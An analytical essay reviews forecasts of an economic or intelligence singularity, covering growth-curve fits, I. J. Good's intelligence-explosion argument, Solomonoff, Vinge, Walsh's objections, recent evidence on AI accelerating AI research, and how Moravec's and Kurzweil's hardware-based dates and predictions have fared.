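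Kremer tested this on regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. If he was right, the largest regions should have progressed furthest by the time European ships reconnected them around 1500. As he predicted, the combined land mass of Europe, Asia and Africa had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, in that order. The people of tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, had died out. This comparison is better evidence than a fitted curve because it doesn't rely on guesses about ancient growth rates. But there were only five regions, and they differed in climate, crops and animals as well as in size.

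Kremer's cycle depended on extra food leading to a larger population. From the nineteenth century onwards, parents who became better off began having fewer children, first in the richest countries and later in most others. Their societies spent the extra income on schooling, houses and machines. A machine such as a tractor could replace several farm workers but could not invent better machines. If Kremer's account is right, this explains why the growth of the world economy also stopped accelerating sometime in the 1960s or 1970s.

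AI could in principle restore the cycle. If a computer can do a researcher's whole job, a society can add researchers by buying computers, without waiting twenty years for children to grow up. The researchers produce ideas, the ideas raise output, and the output pays for more computers. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion could happen inside a single laboratory, but this cycle runs through the whole economy, so mines, factories and power stations would also have to expand.

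Growth would accelerate only with a large increase in researchers, because ideas have become harder to find. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues estimated that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years just to keep its growth rate steady. AI could easily supply that extra effort if the number of computers were the only limit, but the time experiments take may also limit research. A drug trial, for example, takes years no matter how many researchers there are.

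### Later curves

Economists and others have since fitted curves to the whole of economic history, but they disagree about its shape. In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson found that two million years of world output fitted a series of exponential periods. Output doubled every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting, and every 909 years when they farmed. His figure for industry was 6.3 years, a rate the world economy had not yet fully reached. Growth in each period was roughly a hundred times faster than in the last. He said this pattern, based on only two transitions, "weakly suggests" that another period could begin within a century, with a doubling time measured in days. His curve never reaches infinity unless new periods keep arriving for ever, each much shorter than the one before.

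The Russian social scientist Andrey Korotayev and his colleagues preferred a hyperbola. They found that world output from AD 1 to 1973 closely followed a constant divided by the square of the time remaining until 2005. They explained the square by saying that population had followed a hyperbola and output per person had risen in step with population, so total output rose with the square of population. Taken literally, the curve reached infinity on 23 July 2005. They published it at about that time and said the pattern had ended in the 1970s, so the date was not a failed forecast. In 2018 Korotayev fitted similar curves to two lists of milestones in the history of life and technology, one of them Ray Kurzweil's, and found singularities in about 2027 and 2029. He thought progress would begin to slow at about those dates.

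David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published the most careful version of this claim in 2020. Earlier authors had fitted a single curve to the data, but Roodman's model included random shocks, such as plagues and wars, so it produced a range of possible futures. Fitted to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC, it gave a median date of 2047 for infinite output. Roodman did not believe output could become infinite, and he pointed out that the result was hard to reconcile with the slower growth of recent decades.

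On a curve like Korotayev's, the growth rate in any year is 2 divided by the number of years left before the curve reaches infinity. If the world economy were on such a curve and due to reach infinity in 2047, it would have grown by about 9.5 per cent in 2026, but in recent years it has grown by about 3 per cent. A rate of 3 per cent puts the date 67 years away, in 2093, and the date will stay 67 years away as long as the rate stays at 3 per cent. The economy could still accelerate later, but its recent growth gives no reason to expect it to reach infinity in 2047.

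### The trouble with ancient data

Estimates of the world's population in AD 1 collected by the US Census Bureau range from 170 million to 400 million, while von Foerster's formula gives about 95 million. For the year 1000, the formula gives 187 million, while the lowest estimate is 254 million. The three authors reported a typical error of only 7 per cent, but they measured it against the estimates they had chosen in 1960. Their curve fits later estimates much better for the last few centuries than for the first fifteen centuries AD.

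The figures for economic output are weaker still. Researchers usually calculate ancient output by multiplying an estimated population by an assumed income per person close to the minimum needed to survive. A hyperbola in output therefore partly reflects the hyperbola in population and should not count as separate evidence.

In 2020 Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that such data cannot show whether growth accelerated steadily for thousands of years or jumped once or twice, for example in the Industrial Revolution. Steady acceleration would suggest that growth normally speeds up and that the past fifty years are an exception. If there were only one or two jumps, each may have had its own causes, and the curve is little help in predicting another. Hanson's exponentials and Korotayev's hyperbola both fit similar data well, which supports Garfinkel's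 point.

### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus avoided the problem by using modern statistics. In a study he circulated in 2015 and published in 2021, he asked what we should already see if computing were about to make economic growth accelerate sharply.

One sign that growth is heading for infinity would be people spending a larger share of their income on computing as it gets cheaper. The fastest-improving part of the economy would then grow in importance and pull up the average. But if the price halves and people buy only one and a half times as much, they spend a quarter less on it. Slow-improving goods and services, such as housing and haircuts, then hold back overall growth.

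If machines can easily replace workers, an approaching singularity should also push the share of income going to the owners of capital towards 100 per cent and make productivity grow faster every year. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near. Most of his tests were negative, and productivity growth had slowed. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock were both rising, but so slowly that any singularity would come around the end of the century or later.

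His data came from before the current AI models, so the tests are worth repeating. American productivity is still growing more slowly than it did in the 1950s and early 1960s. Employees' share of income is falling, which is the direction his test requires, but much of the fall happened before AI could have caused it.

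## The claim that machines will design better machines

Nordhaus tested for acceleration across a whole economy, but I. J. Good's intelligence explosion could start with one machine that is better than people at designing machines.

### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He then argued in four steps:

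1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design a better machine than people can.
4. That machine can design a better one still, and so on.

The third step may not follow from the first two, because Good's definition compares the machine with a single person. Thousands of engineers may have worked on the machine, and one that outdoes the best of them could still achieve less than all of them together. Its owners could close the gap by running thousands of copies, if they could afford the computers. The fourth step works only if each new machine is better at designing machines, since one that was better only at chess or translation would end the series.

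Good also replied to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that it was pointless to build a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be a waste of money, but he thought it "fairly probable" that twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one. He gave no evidence for this. If he was wrong, engineers could reach the human level and then be stuck there for a long time.

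Good's best-known conclusion is that people would never have to invent anything again after the first ultraintelligent machine, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People often leave out this condition. Walsh, for example, ends his quotation just before it, and Good omitted it when he repeated the claim at the end of his paper. Good opened the paper by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine early. According to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, which Roanoke College quotes on a web page about Good, Good later suspected that the word "survival" should be replaced with "extinction".

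### Two premises he left out

The argument shows that a series of better machines could begin. For the series to become an explosion, two more things must be true:

- Each improvement must not become too hard for the improved designer.
- Nothing outside design, such as experiments, chips or energy, must set the pace.

Chalmers calls a version of the first premise the proportionality thesis: more intelligent designers are proportionately better at designing intelligent machines.

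Suppose each generation of machines has twice the ability of the last and works twice as fast on the next design, and the first generation takes two years. If every design needs the same amount of work, each generation takes half as long as the one before. If every design needs twice as much work as the last, each generation takes two years. If every design needs four times as much, each generation takes twice as long as the one before.

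| Generations | Ability | Years if each takes half as long | Years if each takes two years | Years if each takes twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.5 | 6 | 14 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.9 | 10 | 62 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.996 | 20 | 2,046 |
| Without end | Infinite | 4 | Never | Never |

If machines double in ability with each generation and the first generation takes two years, the growth that follows depends on how long later generations take. If each takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into four years, as in Chalmers's speed explosion. If each takes two years, growth is exponential. If each takes twice as long as the one before, ability rises by the same amount every year, so the percentage growth rate keeps falling. The machines improve themselves in all three cases, so self-improvement alone is not enough to produce an explosion.

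If designs stay equally hard but every generation also needs six months for making chips and running experiments, ten generations take about nine years instead of four. Later generations take barely more than six months each, so growth approaches an exponential, which never reaches infinity. Most people would still call this an explosion, because ability that doubles every six months grows a thousandfold in five years.

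Good (1962) had considered some of these difficulties three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He suggested in a note that a brain above a certain size might be impossible to organise, just as businesses and countries can be too large. He also admitted that machine intelligence might have a "ceiling", in which case the hope for explosive progress would lie in specially bred human geniuses, but he thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling. An editor of the book added that some scientific problems might take even a very good artificial intelligence a very long time.

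### Turing's millennium and Good's dates

Alan Turing said in 1951 that machines might overtake people. *Mocking AI Panic* (2015) merges remarks from two of his talks that year. In a BBC broadcast he called the prospect remote but "not astronomically remote", and said that if it came at all it would "almost certainly be within the next millennium", or by 2951. In a talk at Manchester he said that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", because machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He did not mention machines designing machines.

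In a 1951 review of Douglas Hartree's book *Calculating Instruments and Machines*, quoted on the web page *recursive self-improvement*, Good wrote that a machine would probably go from being inferior to people to being superior "if the machine could do its own programming". AI models now do much of their makers' programming, yet people are still better than them at some kinds of intellectual work. Programming turned out to be easier to automate than Good expected, at least compared with everything else people do.

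Good first described the explosion in a lecture at IBM in December 1958, which the company printed as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). He argued that once a good enough machine had been built, for perhaps $100 million, its owners could set it to design a better one and "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". He thought the result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race. He also expected very little warning, because he thought no artificial brain would be really useful until it was close to the critical size. He therefore valued research that simulated intelligence on ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

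| Year of forecast | What Good forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful" artificial brain, if anyone builds one within 100 years | About 1979, with a range of 1972 to 1989 |
| 1962 | Machines that design better machines, and an explosion in science | 1978 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | By the end of 2000 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, with a range of 1984 to 2004 |

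The 1959 range comes from Good's estimate of "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". It applied only if somebody succeeded within a century, which he again thought "odds on", or more likely than not. With his 1962 guess, he gave a cost of between $50 million and $5 billion. He reasoned that the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Matching a human baby would then take only a bigger brain of the same kind, and matching a baby Newton only a little more.

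Muehlhauser found the 1970 date. In eight years, Good's best guess had moved by 16 years, from 1978 to 1994. In the same article, *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), he proposed an association to deal with the dangers of such machines. The last of his ranges ended in 2004, and no ultraintelligent machine had been built. The 1965 forecast allowed for failure, but the other three dates failed too, and all of them rested on much the same reasoning.

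Good was more accurate about the machine's design. In 1965 he expected a very large artificial neural network that worked on many things at once, learned by reward and punishment, and handled ordinary language with ease. That is a fair outline of the AI models of the 2020s. His details were less accurate. He proposed tiny radio transmitters to connect the artificial neurons, and said that large computers would "surely" run at a billion pulses a second by about 1980. The Cray-1, the leading supercomputer of the late 1970s, ran at 80 million.

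His fallback forecast of 1962 is the most impressive because it closely resembles the chatbots of 2023. If the explosion failed, he wrote, people would have to be satisfied with machines that were "merely fantastically useful" for finding information. These would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of the music and poetry would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people.

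### Solomonoff's infinity point

Ray Solomonoff, who had attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, turned the argument into equations in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985). He listed milestones that began with a general theory of problem solving and ended with a machine many times as capable as all the world's computer scientists, whose number he estimated at several thousand.

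Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting machines as well as people and starting at 1. Let x be the computing power a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and R the rate of spending on artificial scientists. His two equations were:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The first assumption is that the community grows faster when computing is cheaper. The second is that the percentage rate at which computing improves is proportional to the number of scientists. He chose A = 0.1733 so that, with a community of constant size, x would double every four years, the rate he thought normal in 1985.

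To combine them, write the second equation as dx/dt = Acx and replace x on the right with (dc/dt)/R. Then dx/dt = (A/R)c(dc/dt), so x = 1 + A(c² − 1)/2R. Putting this into the first equation gives:

dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

The growth rate of c depends on its square, so growth is hyperbolic and c reaches infinity in a finite time. This takes less than five years if one year's spending, at starting prices, would buy the equivalent of the whole human community (R = 1). It takes about 11 years if the spending would buy a tenth of the community (R = 0.1), and about 21 years if it would buy a hundredth.

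Solomonoff guessed that hardware as powerful as a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. A community of ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion, but if prices halved every four years, it would cost about $100 million by 2025. Spending $10 million a year from that year would buy a tenth of the community annually, which puts the "infinity point" in about 2036.

He did not believe in the infinity, which he called "a bit high," but he thought a hundredfold growth in those 11 years was very likely. He noted that infinities in science usually mean that the equations no longer hold. 2036 was when he expected the hardware to be cheap enough, and the date assumed that the software would be ready by then. He thought the general theory the software needed could take anything from one to fifty years, most likely between two and twenty-five.

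The deadline for his prediction is ten years away. Its weakest part is the second equation, in which doubling the number of scientists always doubles the rate at which computing improves.

### Vinge's open window

Vernor Vinge's first published version of the claim, in 1983, gave no date for when it would happen. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, quotes Vinge's forecast that people would soon create "intelligences greater than our own" and that history would then reach a transition as hard to see into as the inside of a black hole. Fisher and Severini note that Vinge said the process leading to this result could not yet be predicted and was "not important".

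Vinge was more definite in 1993. He predicted greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, largely because computer hardware was steadily improving. He then repeated Good's argument, adding that each new intelligence would create the next "on a still-shorter time scale". This matches the table's first column of years, where each generation takes less time than the last, but he gave no reason to think designs would not get harder.

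Vinge argued by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people can test ideas in their heads thousands of times faster. He expected machines that ran such tests faster still to bring a change as great as the one from animals to humans. The analogy works only for problems that can be solved by thinking, without experiments.

Fisher and Severini point out that he also added competition as a new reason in 1993. He argued that having such a machine would be so great an advantage that people would do anything to build it first. If he was right, a slow start to the explosion would attract more money and effort, which would make the explosion harder to stop but would not make the design problems easier.

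Vinge's forecast did not come true before 2005, its earlier limit, and its later limit is four years away. Whether AI has already met the forecast depends on what counts as greater than human. AI models surpass people at many tasks, but Vinge expected an intelligence that would drive progress by itself, and people still choose the direction of AI research.

### Walsh's objections

In 2016 Toby Walsh gave six arguments against runaway growth, two of which do little to weaken Good's argument. One is that a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. This counts against the idea that faster chips alone will produce intelligence, but Good was relying on better designs. Walsh also argued that even exponential improvement cannot overcome problems that take more than exponential time, or make an undecidable problem decidable. That is true, but an intelligence explosion only requires machines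 to keep finding better designs, which they may be able to do without solving every problem. Chess programs, for example, became champions without being able to analyse the whole game.

His argument about limits is harder to assess. The laws of physics limit every machine, and intelligence may have other limits that nobody has discovered. Walsh saw no reason to suppose that people are close to such a limit, or that it is far above us. If it is far above us, there could be an enormous intelligence explosion before machines reached it.

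Walsh also asked why human intelligence should be the tipping point, when it is only one region on a scale that runs from cockroaches upwards. The best answer is that people design the machines, so machines could begin to take over the job when they reach human ability. But that assumes people are clever enough to build a machine that can improve on itself, which he said the argument had to prove.

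Walsh thought one of his strongest points was that being good at a task differs from being good at improving one's ability to do it. He wrote that deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, but that this had not improved deep learning itself. People likewise find it easier to learn a skill than to learn how to learn.

This was a fair description of 2016, but it no longer holds. Klainerman describes AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that proposes and tests changes to algorithms, including some used to train the language model it runs on. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own coding software and tests the changes on programming problems. Some of the changes make it better at further rewriting.

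Klainerman does not think such systems come close to a self-sustaining process. He points out that biologists have made many of the components of life but have not gotten them to sustain one another as a living cell. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because AI laboratories already have a complete process that produces better models, though it still includes people.

His other objection is that machines optimise towards goals people set, and nobody can say what goal would have led a machine from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. But natural selection had no such goal either, and it produced Newton and Einstein. Good made a related point in 1959, when he called evolution "extremely wasteful and blind" and expected people to direct artificial selection intelligently.

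### When ideas get harder to find

Diminishing returns are a more serious difficulty. Walsh quotes Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, who wrote that the more scientists understand about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to get further. Allen called this a "complexity brake". Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that research productivity had fallen across the American economy, including in computer chips. Doubling the number of components on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. The doubling time stayed at about two years, whereas under Solomonoff's second equation the extra researchers would have made it 18 times shorter.

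But this doesn't rule out an explosion in chips. There were about 21 doublings in that time, so each needed roughly 15 per cent more research than the last. If the researchers were programs, a doubling in computing power per dollar would let a laboratory run twice as many for the same money. With twice the workers and 15 per cent more work, each doubling would take a little under 60 per cent as long as the one before, so even an unlimited number of doublings would take a finite time.

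The same calculation gives the opposite result for the economy as a whole. At 2 per cent growth a year, productivity doubles in 35 years. If the research effort needed for that growth doubles every 13 years, it rises more than sixfold in that time. If doubling productivity allows only twice as many researchers, each doubling takes more than three times as long as the last. Both calculations assume that programs can replace researchers completely and that experiments and factories never cause delays. Even so, they show that ideas can get harder to find in both cases while progress slows in only one.

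### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Evidence from the companies themselves is mixed. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment.

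Writing code is only part of research. If it took a third of a team's time and machines did it instantly, the team would work only one and a half times as fast. People would still have to choose the questions, wait for experiments and decide what the results meant.

A month later the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to disagree with his own company. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the recent gains. Both accounts could be true if AI is doing a growing share of the work while the work gets harder. Progress could then stay steady when it would have slowed without the AI. But Kavukcuoglu was also promoting a product, and only the October report gave measurements.

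*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) provides better evidence of research ability. It tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on eight open-ended tasks in AI research. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran every experiment so that differences in programming skill could not affect the result. Compared with the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts, the model was 2.3 times as efficient in its use of computing power. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

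The result is directly relevant to the premise that experiments must not limit the speed of progress, because a researcher who chooses experiments better needs fewer of them. But doubling every three months is exponential growth, and about three doublings were too few to show whether the interval was shrinking. The eight tasks also omit much of a laboratory's work, such as deciding which problems deserve a year of effort.

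In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, fewer than outsiders had usually estimated. This supports Good's argument, since it means design can improve a great deal without ever-larger training runs. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas. His account doesn't establish how much of the progress in algorithms was due to AI and how much to people.

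The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shortened its forecasts in November 2026 because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. The shorter forecasts may prove right, but a single speed-up is compatible with every column of the table. An explosion requires each speed-up to bring the next one sooner.

### Testing the event horizon

Klainerman quotes two claims from 2025 that the process was already under way. On 23 February Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, wrote that "we are on the event horizon of the singularity". In June Sam Altman wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started".

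Altman's sentence opens his essay "The Gentle Singularity". Later in the essay, he made the more modest claim that AI was helping researchers build better AI. He called this a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement and distinguished it from a system updating its own code without people. He also forecast that 2026 would probably bring systems that could work out novel insights. This came true when AI models solved famous open problems in mathematics that year.

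The event horizon is a poor subject for a forecast. In physics it is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return, and a person who fell through a large one would notice nothing unusual. Someone who says that humanity has crossed such a boundary can therefore dismiss the objection that daily life still seems ordinary. If the phrase means that nobody can now stop the process, a government could test the claim by ordering its laboratories to stop training new models. If progress then ended, the process had not passed a point of no return.

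If the claim means that machines now drive their own improvement, a laboratory could test it more easily. It would give an AI system a fixed amount of computing power and let no one else change the design. It would also choose its measure beforehand because, as Walsh points out, growth in intelligence that is exponential on one scale is linear on another. It could measure how many days each generation takes to halve the cost of training a model to a stated standard. If five successive generations took 60, 40, 27, 18 and 12 days, Good's argument would have its first direct support. If the intervals stayed near 60 days, the machine would be improving itself at a constant rate, and if they grew from 60 to 90, 135, 200 and 300 days, Walsh would be right about diminishing returns.

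## The claim that computing power sets the date

Solomonoff and Vinge both expected cheaper computers to help bring about their predictions. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil went further and calculated dates from the price of computing. Their method has three steps:

1. Estimate how many calculations a second a computer needs to do the work of a human brain.
2. Plot how many calculations a second a fixed sum of money has bought over the years, and extend the line.
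3. Read off the year in which the line reaches the brain.

A forecast based on computing power gives the year when a powerful enough computer becomes affordable. Human-level AI would arrive that year only if somebody had written the right program by then.

### Moravec's calculation

In the early 1970s Moravec worked on computer vision at Stanford as a student of John McCarthy. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), he recalls that the laboratory's mainframe was far too slow to interpret pictures from two cameras in real time, which is a small part of what a brain does. McCarthy thought existing computers were fast enough and was waiting for conceptual breakthroughs.

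Moravec's best-known estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain appeared in his 1988 book, *Mind Children*. He compared the retina, a layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye that detects edges and movement, with robot-vision programs that did similar work. He calculated that a computer would need a billion calculations a second to match the retina and, scaling up by the number of neurons, ten trillion to match the whole brain. *The Universal Robot* put this at ten thousand times the power of a Cray-2, then a leading supercomputer.

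He also found that machine calculation had been improving about a thousandfold every twenty years, or doubling every two years. A ten-thousandfold improvement takes a little over 13 doublings, or about 27 years. The Cray-2 appeared in 1985, so a supercomputer at a similar price should have matched the brain in about 2012. Moravec was slightly more optimistic in *Mind Children*, where he expected a $10 million supercomputer to have enough power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to have it by 2030.

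| Year of estimate | Calculations a second for a brain | When Moravec expected the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | About 1984, if a government spent billions on it |
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | About 2000, in a supercomputer, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | Before 2010 for $10 million, by 2030 for $1,000 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | The 2020s, for about $1,000 |

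The first two forecasts depended on spending that never came, so their dates cannot be counted as simple misses.

### How an error in the estimate moves the date

If matching the brain takes more computing power than expected, the predicted date moves later by the number of extra doublings multiplied by the time each one takes. A thousandfold underestimate is about ten doublings. If performance doubles every 18 months, that adds 15 years and moves Moravec's date from 2030 to 2045.

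| Computing power needed | Delay if it doubles every year | Every 18 months | Every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the estimate | 3 years | 5 years | 7 years |
| 1,000 times | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years |
| 1 million times | 20 years | 30 years | 40 years |

The method therefore tolerates large errors about the brain, but it still gives a wide range of plausible dates. According to AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, Anders Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated when a $1 million project could buy enough hardware. They got a date between 2019 and 2044 from the retail price of computing, and between 2042 and 2087 from the price of supercomputers.

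### The hardware came before the robots

Moravec's 1988 hardware forecasts were good. He reports that Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion calculations a second, several years before the 2010 date he had forecast. In November 2020 Microsoft began selling a $499 games console that could do 12 trillion calculations a second, nearly ten years before the date he had forecast for the personal computer.

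The robots he predicted did not arrive on the same schedule. In *The Universal Robot*, he expected a first generation between 2000 and 2010 that would clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients, using only a billion calculations a second. Ordinary personal computers had passed that speed by 2010, but no robot on sale had the programs, hands and sensors to do such a range of jobs, and household robots that can are still not common in 2026.

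Moravec expected machines to reason well only between 2030 and 2040, after they had learned to see and move. But by 2026 AI models were solving famous mathematical problems, while robots still struggled with kitchen tasks. Moravec himself had given the best explanation, which is that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to make animal brains very efficient at seeing and moving, while abstract reasoning is a recent skill that people do rather badly. The observation that reasoning is easier for machines than perception and movement is now called Moravec's paradox.

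### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil built a reading machine for blind people in 1976 and later worked on speech recognition. He began studying trends because many inventions fail because they reach the market too early or too late. In a 1995 talk, *Turing's Prophecy* (Kurzweil, 2001), he said that every calculator and computer since 1890 lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart, which means exponential growth.

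Kurzweil compared the repeated doubling of computing power to the legend of the inventor of chess, who asked an emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. The first 32 squares take about 4 billion grains, which an emperor could supply. All 64 take about 18 billion billion. Kurzweil counted roughly 32 doublings in computing since the early 1940s, so he thought the changes people had seen by 1995 were small compared with those to come.

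Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" attributes the trend to people using the latest technology to create the next. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), he wrote that growth in the computing power a dollar buys was "doubly exponential", meaning that the doubling time gets shorter. He accepted that each kind of hardware follows an S-curve. For example, engineers could not keep shrinking vacuum tubes in the 1950s, which created pressure to find a replacement. Transistors then began a new S-curve, followed by integrated circuits. A chain of S-curves, each starting as the last flattens, can look like one long exponential.

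Kurzweil also applied the law to the evolution of life and the history of the universe. Armstrong and colleagues tested it by imagining different histories, in which a meteor delayed complex life by millions of years or a worse Black Death ruined Europe before the Renaissance. Because such accidents could have changed the timing of these developments, they concluded that the broad law was almost certainly wrong. They considered the narrower claim about computers more plausible, because they found it hard to imagine the past fifty years of technological civilisation without exponential improvement in computing.

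### Modis's objection

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis objected that exponential growth in the real world is the early part of an S-curve. The two are hard to tell apart at first. Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, while another starts the same way but has a limit of 100. After three years they are at 8 and 7.5, a difference that measurement error could hide. After seven years they are at 128 and 56.

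Kurzweil replied that when one technology's curve flattens, another takes over. That has happened several times, and experts have often announced the end of progress in computing too soon. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) describes how engineers in the mid-1970s wrote many articles explaining why chips could not improve much further. Progress then sped up, but similar articles appeared in 1996.

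A new computing technology may not improve as fast as the one it replaces. In the mid-2000s, chips stopped getting much faster at doing one calculation after another because they grew too hot. Manufacturers switched to chips that did many calculations at once, and progress continued more slowly. Researchers at Epoch AI found in 2022 that the computing power a dollar buys in graphics chips had been doubling about every two and a half years. Growth was still exponential, but the doubling time had not kept shrinking as Kurzweil expected.

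The software engineer Dan Luu argues in *futurist predictions* (Luu) that Kurzweil could have known this. Luu recalls that lecturers were already teaching undergraduates why the fast growth of the late 1990s would not last. Luu thinks Kurzweil looked at the shape of the curve without studying how engineers made chips.

Modis made the opposite mistake. He fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off near 72 per cent of the population, but use in the United States later passed 90 per cent. Fitting an S-curve requires estimating its limit, which is hard to do with data from before the curve flattens.

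### The dates that stayed and the dates that moved

| Kurzweil's book | A machine passes the Turing test | Singularity |
|---|---|---|
| *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) | 2020 to 2070 | No date |
| *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) | 2029 | No date |
| *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) | 2029 | 2045 |
| *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) | 2029 | 2045 |

The fifty-year range in the first row comes from a passage that Kurzweil Technologies reproduced. In it, Kurzweil warned that his prediction might be no more accurate than Turing's. He later narrowed the range to a single date, which he has kept since 1999. He treats passing a demanding Turing test as evidence of human-level AI.

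AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) describes Kurzweil's 2045 date for the singularity as an extrapolation from hardware combined with a guess about how much machine computation would disrupt society. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy about 10¹⁷ calculations a second in the early 2030s and 10²⁶ by 2045. He thought the machine intelligence created each year would by then be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. He did not explain why the singularity should come at a billion times rather than a thousand or a trillion.

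The calculation also requires hardware to improve a billionfold, from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶, in about 13 years. That is 30 doublings, or one about every five months. At one doubling every two years, the same growth would take 60 years and end in the 2090s.

Kurzweil revised or missed many of his other dates. In 1999 he predicted that a $1,000 computer in 2019 would match a human brain, which he estimated could do 20 quadrillion calculations a second. A $1,000 graphics chip in 2019 could do about 13 trillion, or roughly 1/1,500 as many. Luu quotes his 2001 forecast that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to life expectancy every year. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved this date to 2029. He also overstated how fast life expectancy was already rising, putting the gain at almost half a year every year when it was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States.

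The 2029 date was based partly on the hardware forecast for 2019. That forecast missed by a factor of more than a thousand, so the reasoning behind 2029 needed to be revised, even if the date turns out to be right.

### Scoring the predictions

Kurzweil reviewed his own predictions for 2009 and counted 115 of 147 as entirely correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning likely to come true within a year or two, for a total of 86 per cent. In an earlier count of predictions from the same book, discussed in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he accepted 102 of 108.

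Armstrong and colleagues split the book's claims for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them in random order. One volunteer judged all 172, and the nine made 531 judgements in total. In 2020 Armstrong organised a similar test of the predictions for 2019, with 34 volunteers and 105 statements.

| Scorer | Predictions for | Statements | True | True or nearly true | False or mostly false |
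|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 78% | 86% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 27% | 42% | 46% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 12% | 24% | 65% |

The volunteers' percentages are shares of all their judgements, and the rest were "cannot decide". Kurzweil marked the remaining 12 per cent of his predictions "partially correct". *Assessing Kurzweil* reports that a separate group judged 30 per cent of the 2009 predictions true and 57 per cent false, though Armstrong and colleagues consider that group's test less rigorous.

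Kurzweil and the nine volunteers mostly disagreed about what the predictions meant. Lateness does not explain the gap between them, because the volunteers also accepted anything that had come true by 2011. Kurzweil had written that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marked this correct, and his evidence included a range of clothing with up to 24 hidden pockets for gadgets. Most readers would not call a phone in a jacket pocket embedded in the jacket. The volunteers were also told to ask whether a prediction would have helped somebody in 1999 plan for the future.

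The same judgements can produce different scores, depending on how they are counted. *dan luu on futurist predictions* discusses how Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, compared "true" and "weakly true" with "false" and "weakly false". The nine volunteers' judgements give Kurzweil a score of 27 per cent if only "true" counts, 42 per cent if "weakly true" is included, and 48 per cent if undecided cases are then left out. Luu scored a different list of predictions, from Wikipedia, and gave him 7 per cent.

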